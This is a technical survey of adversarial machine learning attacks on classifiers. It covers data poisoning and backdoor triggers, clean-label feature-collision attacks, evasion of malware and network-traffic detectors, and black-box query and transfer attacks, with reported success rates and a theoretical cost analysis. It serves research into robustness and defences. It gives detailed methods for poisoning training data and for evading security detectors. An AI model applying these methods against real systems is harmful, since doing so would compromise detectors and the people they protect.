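An attacker can take a shortcut when the learner is simple, as in the attack on SpamBayes that Huang and colleagues describe. SpamBayes is a spam filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate messages. An attacker who wants the filter to block a particular legitimate message, such as a competitor's offer, sends emails containing words the message is likely to use. Once the filter has trained on these emails as spam, the words' scores rise and the message is more likely to be blocked. Rare words are the easiest to influence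 because their scores are based on few messages. In an inbox of 5,000 emails, the attack was highly effective with a small share of poisoned messages, even though the attacker had only a 50% chance of guessing each word of the target message.

Huang and colleagues call this an availability attack because legitimate mail gets lost. The NIST taxonomy classifies the poisoning of a few chosen samples as an integrity attack, a category it defines more broadly as making the system produce the predictions the attacker wants. Different papers can therefore classify the same attack differently.

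In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data and later adds a trigger to the input. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who tampers with training images so that a vision system fails to detect anyone whose shirt shows a certain symbol. Because the attack needs the trigger, it doesn't work on a sample that the attacker cannot change.

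The attacker's budget also changes. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who can insert a few arbitrary samples from attackers who can alter many samples slightly. A norm, which measures the size of an alteration, suits only the second type. For the first, researchers usually report the percentage of training data that is poisoned, but Schwarzschild and colleagues found that attack success rates varied with dataset size even when that percentage stayed at 1%.

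### Feature collision

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who can neither alter the chosen image nor control any labels. The attacker might leave poisoned images online for a company to collect and a person to label by eye. Each poisoned image therefore has to look like an ordinary member of the target class. An attacker who could choose the labels would only need to submit the chosen image with the wrong label.

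The attack uses the fact that all but the last layer of a deep network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer is a linear classifier on those features. Let $\phi$ be the function that computes the features, $x$ the chosen image, say of a fish, and $b$ an image from the target class, say of a dog. The poison is

$$p = \arg\min_z\ \|\phi(z)-\phi(x)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|z-b\|_2^2$$

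Minimizing the first term brings the poison's features close to those of the fish. The second term keeps the poison looking like the dog, so that people label it "dog", and β sets the weight of this term. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that lowers the first term and a step that pulls the image back towards $b$. The formula doesn't include the training data, so the attacker avoids the repeated training that makes the general problem hard.

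A toy example shows why the classifier then labels the fish a dog. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers with a single feature, $\phi(z) = z_1 + 20z_2$. The dog $b$ = (1, 0) has a feature value of 1, and the fish $x$ = (7, 0) has a feature value of 7. With β = 1, the poison is (1.015, 0.299). It is only 0.30 from the dog, while the fish is 6 from the dog, but its feature value is 6.985, close to the fish's 7.

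Suppose the clean training data contain dogs at feature values 0, 1 and 2 and fish at 9, 10 and 11, and training puts the boundary halfway between the closest dog and the closest fish. The boundary is at 5.5, so the classifier correctly labels $x$ a fish. Adding the poison, labeled "dog", moves the boundary to 7.99, so the classifier now labels $x$ a dog, although nobody has altered $x$.

More generally, if the classifier learns the poison's label and $x$ is closer to the poison in feature space than the decision boundary is, then $x$ must be on the poison's side. Training optimizes the classifier to label the poison correctly, but not $x$, because only the poison is in the training data.

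Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network that someone else trained, freezes its feature layers and trains only a new last layer. They used the image classifier Inception v3, with 900 dogs and 900 fish as clean training data. They ran the attack 1,099 times, once for each test image, and it succeeded every time with a single poison per attack. The median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%, while accuracy on the other test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

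They caution that a 100% success rate isn't generally achievable. The last layer had 2,048 features and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison. The boundary could rotate, by 23 degrees on average, to include the poison without misclassifying any of the clean examples.

When all the layers are retrained, one poison is no longer enough. The early layers change so that the poison's features return to those of ordinary dogs, while the features of $x$ stay where they were. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of $x$, at 30% opacity, into each of 50 different base images before optimising them. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier assigned the chosen class to $x$. On a small network for CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. When the aim was to have aeroplanes labelled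 as frogs, the attack succeeded for 53% of random aeroplanes and 70% of the 50 that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence.

### How reliable is it?

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls feature collision reliable if the attacker has the victim's feature extractor. Other networks compute different features, so a collision in one may not be a collision in another. The convex polytope attack tries to avoid this problem by crafting several poisons so that a weighted average of their features equals the features of the target input $x$. If all the poisons are on one side of a linear boundary in feature space, $x$ must be on that side too, even if none of them is close to it.

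Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both attacks under the same conditions. They first recreated the original set-ups, where feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and convex polytope in 88%. When they trained the victim with a more common optimiser and with randomly flipped and cropped images, as most developers do, these rates fell to 51% and 19%. Feature collision also depends on the exact image, and succeeds only 7% of the time if the victim is given a mirror image of $x$. Some of the original poisons were conspicuous, including a supposed image of a cat that nobody could recognise.

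The benchmark limits every poison to an L∞ change of 8 brightness levels and picks the images at random. It covers transfer learning, with and without knowledge of the victim's feature extractor, and training from scratch. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, including those of two newer attacks. Bullseye Polytope is a variant of convex polytope, and Witches' Brew matches gradients instead of features.

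| Attack | Transfer learning, known extractor | Transfer learning, unknown extractor | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% |

Feature collision is therefore much less reliable than originally reported, even against a known, frozen extractor. But the newer attacks show that targeted poisoning in general is still a serious threat. On a second dataset, TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope always succeeded against a known extractor, and succeeded 44% of the time against models trained from scratch. These results are from 2020 and 2021, so they don't cover more recent attacks or defences.

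### Does the change have to be small?

Most work on evasion assumes that the attacker's change to the input must have a small norm. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that real attackers seldom face this limit. A fraudster can wear a wig to fool a face recogniser, for example, and nobody will compare the photograph with an unaltered original.

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, because an attacker would rather use all the allowed perturbation to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong class. The idea of minimal perturbation goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, and the smallest change is the right measure of how sensitive a network is. To test a classifier against attack, Biggio and Roli recommend plotting its accuracy as the allowed perturbation grows. In their robot-vision experiment, a defence that rejected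 unusual inputs worked only against small perturbations. Larger ones gave the altered images the same features as real members of the target class, so a test at one small perturbation size would have made the defence look better than it was.

The available evidence on real attacks is consistent with this. Vassilev and colleagues report on a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. However, the study would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong, as a well-optimised one might have done.

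Limiting the attacker to changes with a small norm is usually defended as a measurable minimum test. A classifier that fails it will also fail against any attacker who can make all of those changes and many others, although passing it proves much less. This is a good argument for images, where an attacker who controls the file can set each pixel freely. It is weaker for programs and network traffic, because many small changes to their features are impossible to make, so a detector might fail the test only on inputs that no attacker could send.

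### From features back to a working file

A malware detector extracts features from a program, such as counts of certain instructions. An attack on those features produces only another list of numbers, so the attacker still has to build a program that has these features and works as intended. Researchers call this the step from feature space to problem space.

A perturbed feature vector may not correspond to any real input. Suppose a detector of malicious network traffic records the number of packets, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. A connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average of 500. A gradient attack might lower the average to 300 and leave the other features unchanged, but no connection can have those features. The attacker can get an average of 300 by adding 10 packets of 100 bytes each, which makes 20 packets and 6,000 bytes. The perturbation is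 now (10, 1000, −200) instead of (0, 0, −200), about five times as long under L2, although the extra packets take the attacker almost no effort to add. The changes in packet count and total bytes may also affect the detector's output, so the attacker has to check the class again.

One solution is to build dependencies between features into $\Phi$, the set of permitted alterations. Vassilev and colleagues describe two methods. FENCE keeps related features consistent during the gradient search, and the other method learns the rules from data and moves each candidate to a point that obeys them. In both studies, attacks designed for images often produced impossible inputs. Pierazzi and colleagues instead defined the attack on the programs themselves, and built working Android malware that evaded detection. A common restriction for malware is that feature counts may only go up, as in an early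 attack on PDF files that could only add keywords.

A perturbation printed on glasses or stuck to a road sign has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, and the attacker can't change the background. Biggio and Roli handle the background by setting the upper and lower limits of each background pixel to its original value.

Turning the desired features into a real input is easy for feature collision on images, because the search changes the pixels directly and always ends with an image. Many programs that extract features from files have no gradient to follow, so an attacker who knows which features a poisoned file should have may still be unable to make the file. Biggio and colleagues also apply the three-part threat model to clustering, with an attacker who adds samples to the data.

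## Attacks by queries and by transfer from another model

An attacker who cannot see the classifier's weights cannot compute its gradients. The attacker can instead send inputs to the classifier and study its outputs, or attack a surrogate model and hope that the result also works on the classifier.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the classifier returns a probability for each class, the attacker can measure the slope of the loss. They raise one input slightly, then lower it slightly, and compare the two losses:

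$$\hat g_i = \frac{\ell(x+he_i,\,t)-\ell(x-he_i,\,t)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector that changes only input $i$, and $h$ is a small step. Suppose the gang whose ransomware sits at (2, 1.5) can see only the toy detector's probabilities. The loss for "harmless" is 1.732 when the encryption measurement is raised by 0.1 and 1.631 when it is lowered by 0.1, so the slope is about 0.51. The same test on keystroke recording gives a slope of 0.31. Both slopes are correct to two decimals, and the gang has learned from four queries that it should lower both measurements.

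Chen and colleagues used this estimate to build *ZOO* (2017), a black-box version of Carlini and Wagner's attack whose loss depends only on the classifier's output and the target class. Using probabilities instead of logits sacrifices very little, because the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits.

Estimating a full gradient takes many queries. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calculates that a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, which has 120,000 inputs, needs 240,000 queries per gradient, or 120,001 with a cruder one-sided estimate. At 240,000 queries per step, an attack with 300 steps would need 72 million. *ZOO* therefore picks inputs at random and updates them without estimating the full gradient.

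Another option is to change all the inputs at once, along a random vector $u$ with normally distributed entries:

$$\hat g = \frac{\ell(x+\mu u,\,t)-\ell(x-\mu u,\,t)}{2\mu}\,u$$

where μ is again a small step. On average, this approximates the true gradient, as *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) explains, but a single estimate can be badly off. In the toy example, $u$ = (0.6, −0.8) gives roughly (0.03, −0.05), which has the wrong sign for keystroke recording. The attacker has to average over many directions, though usually far fewer than there are pixels. Ilyas and colleagues used a method of this kind, called natural evolution strategies. According to Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, it needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier methods.

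One such estimate takes the same number of queries whether or not the attack is targeted. But a targeted attacker needs to see the target label's score, and real services may not show it. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) tested Google Cloud Vision in *On Success and Simplicity*, and it returned at most ten labels, all with a confidence of at least 50%. An untargeted attacker can use the correct label's confidence to measure progress, but a targeted attacker has no score to work with if the target label isn't on the list.

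### When only the label is visible

Some classifiers return only the winning class. A small change to the input then reveals nothing unless the input is right next to a boundary, where the change may flip the label. So the attacker first needs a point on the boundary of the target class's decision region.

Random noise can be enough for an untargeted attack. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) added Gaussian noise to 100 ImageNet pictures. At a standard deviation of 25 brightness levels, each of five networks misclassified between 14% and 33% of the noisy pictures, but none returned the label chosen as the target. Part of the reason is that an untargeted attack succeeds with any of 999 classes, while a targeted attack needs one particular class. Most classes also seem to be absent from the regions that noise reaches. When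 Liu and colleagues mapped a two-dimensional slice through one picture, along one network's gradient and a random direction, no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 classes.

Targeted attacks therefore start with a real image of the target class. They treat its difference from the original image as a very large perturbation, which they then shrink. The boundary attack, which Brendel and colleagues proposed in 2017, moves along the edge of the target region towards the original without leaving the region. Lindqvist lists HopSkipJump (2019) as another attack that needs only the label.

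The geometry-inspired attack, qFool, chooses its steps more deliberately. It begins with a binary search along the straight line between the original $x$ and the target image, which yields a boundary point $P$. One iteration then goes as follows:

1. Add many small random vectors of equal length to $P$, one at a time, and query the classifier on each result.
2. Add up the vectors that led to the target class and subtract the others. The parts that run along the boundary tend to cancel, so the sum points roughly straight into the target region.
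3. Move a short way from $P$ in that direction, to a point $Q$.
4. Search along the line from $x$ to $Q$ for the point where the label changes to $t$. This is the new $P$.

The toy detector shows why the new $P$ is closer. Suppose the gang starts from a harmless program at (0.5, 0). The line from (2, 1.5) enters the harmless region at $P$ = (1, 0.5), a distance of 1.41. Four probes use the vectors (−0.08, 0.06), (−0.06, −0.08), (0.06, 0.08) and (0.08, −0.06). The detector labels the first two results harmless and the other two ransomware, so the sum is (−0.28, −0.04), already close to the correct direction, (−1, 0). A step of 0.2 in the correct direction leads to $Q$ = (0.8, 0.5), and the line from (2, 1.5) to $Q$ enters the harmless region at (1, 0.67), a distance of 1.30. The next iteration reduces the distance to 1.22, and the minimum is 1.12.

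The untargeted version of qFool is simpler because adding noise to the original image reaches a nearby boundary point. The boundary is nearly flat over that short distance, so the attack can estimate the direction at that point and follow it from $x$ itself. On 250 ImageNet pictures, this never took more than four rounds. In a targeted attack, the two images are too far apart for this shortcut, so the attack has to estimate the direction repeatedly along the way.

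Targeted attacks need more queries than untargeted ones. With about 10,000 queries, the untargeted attack on the network VGG-19 reached a typical mean squared error of 0.000012, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In one targeted example, which made the same network label an image of a cardoon as a vase, the error was still 0.00044 after 50,000 queries. Restricting the random vectors to smooth, low-frequency patterns reduced this error to 0.00011.

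Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard compared qFool with the boundary attack on random target classes, using up to 100,000 queries. qFool produced much less distortion over the first several thousand queries, but the boundary attack had caught up by the end. The choice of starting image also matters, and its closeness to the original doesn't reliably predict the result. They tried three sunflower pictures as starting points for getting a school bus labelled "sunflower". The picture furthest from the bus led to about half the final distortion of the closest one.

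### Wrong labels carry over, chosen labels rarely do

A transfer attack may need no queries. The attacker builds the perturbation on a surrogate model with known weights, then sends the finished image to the real classifier, the victim. Szegedy and colleagues had noticed that adversarial examples often work on networks other than the one they were made for, but Liu and colleagues were the first to study whether the attacker's chosen label also carries over.

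"Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks" tested five ImageNet networks (three sizes of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 pictures that all five classified correctly. Each picture was assigned a target label with a very different meaning. Untargeted examples made on one network transferred well, and the other networks classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly. Targeted examples were always given the target label by the network they were made for, but the other networks gave them that label only 0% to 4% of the time.

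Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool one more. Their remedy is to attack an ensemble, by raising the average probability that $K$ surrogates give to the target:

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,p_k(t\mid x+\delta)\Big)+\lambda\,\|\delta\|$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability from surrogate $k$, and the weights $α_k$ add up to 1. If the gang's only surrogate of the toy detector puts the limit for harmless software at 1.2 instead of 1, the gang stops too early, as before. If the gang also has a surrogate with a limit of 0.9 and satisfies both, the program ends up at (0.9, 0.9), and the real detector accepts it. The program has to move farther, 1.25 instead of 1.12.

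With four networks as surrogates, the fifth returned the target label for 38%, 43% and 46% of pictures when it was one of the three ResNets, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The perturbations were also larger, with an average root mean square of about 30 brightness levels instead of 23. Their size doesn't explain the higher success rate, because single-network perturbations of about 31 levels still produced the target label at most 5% of the time. Untargeted ensemble attacks transferred almost perfectly with perturbations of only 17 levels.

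Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own set of labels. It returned labels close to the target for 2% of the images made on VGG-16 and 18% of those made on an ensemble. These figures depend on a person's judgement of which labels are close.

### More steps and a different loss

For several years after this, many researchers thought that targeted transfer from a single network would almost never work. In a 2017 competition, a team that tried it with ten-step attacks reported hit rates close to zero, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Others turned to methods that take a lot of computation because they train extra classifiers or image generators for each target class.

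Zhao and colleagues found that running only ten steps was a large part of the problem. Researchers had been using 20 steps or fewer, as is usual for untargeted attacks, which converge quickly, but targeted attacks keep improving for hundreds of steps. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the usual loss with the negative of the target's logit, $-z_t$. The table gives their success rates for targeted attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to three other networks, on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures with an L∞ budget of 16 brightness levels.

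| Loss | Steps | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 20 | 26.9% | 17.3% | 2.4% |
| Usual loss | 300 | 42.6% | 30.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit loss | 20 | 29.3% | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Logit loss | 300 | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |

The two changes work best together. At the customary 20 steps the losses hardly differ, so a test of the logit loss would have shown little reason to use it. The attacks in all four rows also resize and pad the image at random before computing each gradient, a technique from earlier work that turned out to be essential. This stops the perturbation from relying on quirks of the surrogate. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the experiment five times and got similar averages for the logit loss after 300 steps (71.8%, 62.4% and 10.9%).

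Zhao and colleagues attribute the logit loss's advantage to its constant slope of −1 with respect to the target's logit. The usual loss has a slope of $p_t - 1$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability on the surrogate, so its slope shrinks to −0.01 when $p_t$ reaches 0.99. With the logit loss, the attack continues to strengthen the target long after the surrogate gives it a high probability. This explanation is probably incomplete, because their attack rescales every gradient and then uses only the signs, so a gradient that merely shrinks should produce the same step until rounding errors dominate. The gradients also differ in direction, because the usual loss pushes down the logits of rival classes, and those classes may be different on the victim.

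In their harder tests, the logit attack succeeded 84% of the time when the target was the class that the classifier ranked second on the original image, but only 53% of the time when it was the class ranked last. Success with the usual loss fell from 90% to 25%, so testing only easy targets would have wrongly favored the usual loss. On Google Cloud Vision, with four surrogates and 100 images, the target label appeared in the list for 18% of the images, and the correct label disappeared for 51%.

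### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

The most useful recent comparison is by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, who ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. As in the table above, the surrogate is ResNet-50, the budget is 16 brightness levels under L∞, and the test set consists of 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. The best targeted results on undefended networks mostly come from L2T, an attack that learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. (The text of the paper names a different attack, Everywhere, as the best, but L2T beats it on every undefended network in the results.)

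| Victim | L2T, chosen class | L2T, any wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.5% | 95.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 79.4% | 90.7% |
| Swin (transformer) | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 41.5% | 63.2% |
| Network behind a denoiser (HGD) | 86.8% | 85.5% |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.2% | 48.6% |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| Image purified first (DiffPure) | 2.9% | 42.1% |

Targeted transfer attacks on Inception-v3 rarely succeeded in 2020, but they now produce the chosen label four times out of five. In 2024, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reported a success rate of only 13.6% for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 with the usual loss, even after fine-tuning the perturbation.

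The gap between targeted and untargeted success has narrowed a lot on undefended networks, but the table understates it because the targeted attacks had 300 steps and the untargeted ones only 10. OPS is also a stronger untargeted attack than L2T. It applies transformations to the surrogate model and random perturbations to the adversarial examples, and it causes an error on ViT 90.6% of the time, more than twice as often as L2T produces the chosen class.

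L2T still almost never reaches the chosen class on most of the defended networks. The untargeted figures for these networks exaggerate the gap between targeted and untargeted success. Even the weakest attacks in the benchmark "succeed" about 40% of the time on the adversarially trained network and 26% on randomised smoothing, so many of these errors are probably mistakes the networks would make without an attack. OPS is a puzzling exception among the targeted attacks. It succeeds 36% to 49% of the time on the defences where L2T fails, but only 13% to 34% on undefended networks other than the surrogate. Wang and colleagues don't discuss these figures, and they write that all the attacks have limited effect on defences, so the result needs confirmation.

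High success rates also depend on designing the attack for transfer. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) compares several attacks that make more natural-looking changes to an image. With a ViT as the surrogate, the best of them hit the target 85.5% of the time on the surrogate and at most 1.4% of the time on other undefended networks.

### Do models disagree about what lies beyond the boundary?

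The usual explanation for the gap is that different models have fairly similar boundaries around the correct class but differ more in which class lies beyond them. An untargeted attack only needs the boundaries to be similar. If a perturbation moves the input out of the correct class's region on the surrogate, it probably does so on the victim too, and any wrong label from the victim counts as success.

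Liu and colleagues' maps support this. They drew the decision regions of all five networks on the same slice of image space through a picture of an anemone fish. The borders of the "anemone fish" region lined up closely, although the networks' gradients were nearly at right angles. Far from the original picture, even the three ResNets assigned different labels, but the first wrong label along VGG-16's gradient was "orange" for all three.

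They also measured agreement on more pictures, using untargeted examples made on VGG-16. When two networks both misclassified an image, they gave it the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. With 999 wrong labels available, independent guesses would agree far less often, so the networks share some structure beyond the boundary for a targeted attack to use. They still chose different wrong labels in most cases, which fits the explanation.

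The ensemble attack seems to use the overlap between different networks' target regions. In a slice of input space towards a targeted example made with four networks, the four target regions had almost the same centre. A fifth network, not used in the attack, also had a target region there, but a much smaller one. Nothing steers an attack on a single surrogate towards such a shared area.

This is thin evidence for a general explanation. The maps show two-dimensional slices of a space with many thousands of dimensions, all passing through one image, and the agreement rates come from 100 images and five networks from 2016 or earlier. Agreement also seems to vary widely from image to image. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated, for individual starting images, the probability that a targeted example would transfer. The mean probability was 0.02, and none exceeded 0.6.

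Zhao and colleagues suggest that a targeted attack transfers only if it adds features that many models have learned to associate with the target class, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed by disturbing features that mean nothing to a person. When they removed the perturbation budget, the perturbations began to show recognisable features of the target class. Surrogates trained to withstand small perturbations also produce targeted examples that transfer better, as we would expect if such training makes a network rely on more meaningful features. This explanation is compatible with the earlier one, since shared features would make the models' target regions overlap.

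If so, an attack with a more narrowly specified target should be harder to transfer. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) proposes this for speech recognition, where a targeted attack must produce one exact transcription. There are about $10^{26}$ possible five-word sequences alone, compared with ten classes in CIFAR-10.

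## How much more a chosen class costs than any wrong class

Carlini and Wagner's results show that an attacker with full access to an undefended network can nearly always reach the target class. It is less clear how much larger the perturbation has to be than in an untargeted attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) study this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, using a theorem and attacks on images at four resolutions. In their measurements, the L2 perturbation needed to reach a chosen class is on average 1.5 to 2 times as large as in an untargeted attack, and up to 2.5 times as large for the hardest class. This difference doesn't vanish as images get larger, although the theorem suggests that it would.

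### Risk for a pair, for a target and overall

The adversarial risk of a classifier is the probability that a random sample has a misclassified input within distance ε. For targeted attacks, the definition also has to specify the samples' true class and the target. The basic quantity is the risk for a source class $i$ and a target class $j$:

$$\text{Risk}_\varepsilon^{i\to j} = \Pr_{x\sim\mu_i}\big\{\text{some valid } x' \text{ has } \|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon \text{ and } f(x')=j\big\}$$

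Here $\mu_i$ is the distribution of samples in class $i$. Averaging over all source classes gives the risk for target $j$, and averaging again over all targets gives the overall targeted risk. Every pair of classes has equal weight, however common the two classes are.

Suppose that, at some budget, attackers can make 20% of ransomware and 60% of spyware look harmless. The risk for the target "harmless" is the average, 40%. If the risks for the other two targets are 80% and 60%, the overall risk averages 60%. That is three times the 20% risk that ransomware passes as harmless, which is the only risk the ransomware gang cares about.

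### Why a chosen class might cost little extra

In a space with many dimensions, almost every point is close to any large set, a property called concentration of measure. The cube $[0,1]^n$ contains every possible image with $n$ pixel values. If a set fills at least half of this cube, the share of the cube farther than ε from the set is at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$, whatever $n$ is. This bound is 4% at a distance of 1 and less than 0.001% at a distance of 2. For comparison, two random points in the cube are typically about 45 apart for colour images of 64×64 pixels ($n$ = 12,288).

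Shafahi and others had already applied this to untargeted attacks in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* If a class's decision region fills less than half the cube, the other regions together fill more than half, so almost every point in that class's region is close to a wrong class.

A single target's region may fill far less than half. The proof by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore enlarges it twice:

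1. Let $V_0$ be a share of the cube that every class's region fills at least. Add to the target region all points within $ε_0$ of it, where $ε_0$ is a hair above $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$. The enlarged region now fills at least half the cube. Otherwise the points outside it would fill more than half, and the original target region, which is at least $ε_0$ away from them, would have to be smaller than $V_0$.
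2. Add all points within a further distance ε. At most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ of the cube is now left out.
3. Turn volume into samples. If the density of class $i$ never exceeds $U_i$, at most a share $U_i e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ of its samples is left out. The rest are within $ε + ε_0$ of the target region.

Targeting a chosen class rather than any wrong class thus adds $ε_0$ to the length of the perturbation. If 15 classes had equally large regions, $V_0$ would be 1/15 and $ε_0$ would be 0.93 for images of any size.

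The paper measures distortion as mean squared error, the squared length of the perturbation divided by $n$. If γ stands for $ε^2/n$, the distortion that suffices for a chosen class is

$$\gamma\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi n\gamma}}\right)^2$$

(The paper's final formula has an extra 2 in front of the root. The result is still a valid bound, but a looser one than the derivation gives.)

With γ = 0.00001, a typical change of 0.8 brightness levels per pixel value, and $V_0$ = 1/15, ε is 0.35 for a 64×64 colour image. Adding 0.93 makes the perturbation 3.6 times as long and the mean squared error about 13 times as large. For a 400×400 image, ε is 2.19, and adding 0.93 only doubles the mean squared error. As $n$ grows, the factor approaches 1.

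However, the factor compares two guarantees, and the distortion an attack actually needs may be well below both. The factor also depends only on the product $nγ$, so it would never shrink if the distortion needed for an untargeted attack fell as fast as $n$ rose.

### Real images break the theorem's condition

The guarantee also needs $U_i$ to stay moderate, so each class's images must be spread fairly evenly over the cube, but real images are not. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted the tightest box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which they vary most, and computed $λ = -\ln(\text{volume})/n$. For their vegetable-seed images, λ averaged 0.80 at 32×32 pixels and 2.91 at 96×96. The volume is about $e^{-λn}$, so the fraction of the cube that the images fill shrinks rapidly as image size grows.

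If a class fits into a box that small, its density must reach at least $e^{λn}$ somewhere. The guaranteed probability is then at most $1-e^{-n(\pi\gamma-\lambda)}$, which is above zero only if γ exceeds λ/π. With λ = 0.80, γ must exceed a mean squared error of 0.25, which is more than the 0.17 expected between two random points in the cube. Typical attacks in the paper need a mean squared error of 0.0001 or less, where the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

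The estimates of λ are rough. The box has no volume unless there are more images than dimensions, so the researchers had to generate at least 30,000 flipped, rotated or otherwise altered images per class. But the theorem would apply to such attacks only if λ were thousands of times smaller.

Tightly confined classes don't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, either. Pal, Sulam and Vidal showed earlier that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is tightly confined, and that one does exist if the classes are both tightly confined and well separated. Nobody knows how to check the separation for real images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the vulnerability they measured comes from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the design of neural networks.

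### The measured cost

They used three datasets: VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 dishes) and ResynthDB (images by 10 AI image generators, where the task is to identify the generator). They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the content stayed the same while $n$ changed. For each dataset and resolution, they trained four architectures, each once without a defence and once with each of three defences, for a total of 192 networks.

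The attack followed the gradient in small steps and stopped as soon as it succeeded. The researchers measured the mean squared error at which 90% of untargeted attacks succeed for all the networks, but they report this error for targeted attacks only for the most robust network at each resolution. The table gives these errors, and the differences between targeted and untargeted attacks, in millionths.

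| Dataset, pixels a side | Any wrong class | Average target | Difference | Ratio | Hardest target | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, 64 | 667 | 2,550 | 1,880 | 3.82 | 4,170 | 3,510 | 6.25 |
| VegSeed, 128 | 100 | 332 | 232 | 3.32 | 450 | 350 | 4.50 |
| VegSeed, 256 | 73.6 | 160 | 86.4 | 2.17 | 219 | 145 | 2.97 |
| VegSeed, 400 | 43.2 | 97.1 | 53.9 | 2.25 | 136 | 92.8 | 3.15 |
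| Food-30, 64 | 315 | 1,120 | 805 | 3.56 | 1,720 | 1,400 | 5.46 |
| Food-30, 128 | 149 | 472 | 323 | 3.17 | 746 | 597 | 5.00 |
| Food-30, 256 | 86.5 | 253 | 167 | 2.92 | 359 | 272 | 4.15 |
| Food-30, 400 | 56.6 | 149 | 92.4 | 2.63 | 250 | 193 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB, 64 | 71.1 | 246 | 175 | 3.46 | 459 | 388 | 6.46 |
| ResynthDB, 128 | 37.5 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 2.27 | 128 | 90.3 | 3.41 |
| ResynthDB, 256 | 6.48 | 16.3 | 9.82 | 2.52 | 24.1 | 17.6 | 3.71 |
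| ResynthDB, 400 | 3.28 | 12.8 | 9.52 | 3.90 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 6.48 |

Both kinds of attack need less distortion per pixel as the images get larger. The difference between them also shrinks, except for the hardest ResynthDB target, where it rises from 17.6 to 18.0 at the highest resolution, which the paper's text does not mention. But a shrinking difference is weak evidence for the theorem, because the difference would shrink even if both distortions fell by the same proportion and their ratio stayed the same.

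The ratio is the better test, and its trend is mixed. It is lower at 128 pixels than at 64 in every case, but from 256 to 400 it rises in five cases out of six. The exception is the average target on Food-30, where the ratio falls steadily as image size increases. On ResynthDB, the ratios are higher at 400 pixels than at 64.

The paper attributes the irregularities mainly to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations. They may also arise because the most robust network changes with resolution. On ResynthDB, it was an adversarially trained MobileNet at the two lower resolutions, an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256, and at 400 a classifier built on the pre-trained image encoder CLIP and defended with JPEG compression. On VegSeed, the untargeted cost falls almost sevenfold between 64 and 128 pixels, partly because the most robust network changes from EfficientNet to ResNet-50.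 With ResNet-50 at both resolutions, it would have fallen from 242 to 100.

Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison, since an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at every resolution. Even there, the theorem's argument doesn't explain the falling ratio. In the proof, choosing the class adds a fixed length to the perturbation, about 1.04 for 30 equally large regions. If we convert the measured errors back to lengths, the untargeted perturbation grows from 2.0 to 5.2 between 64 and 400 pixels and the average targeted one from 3.7 to 8.5, so the extra length grows from 1.7 to 3.2. The ratio falls only because the untargeted length grows by a larger factor.

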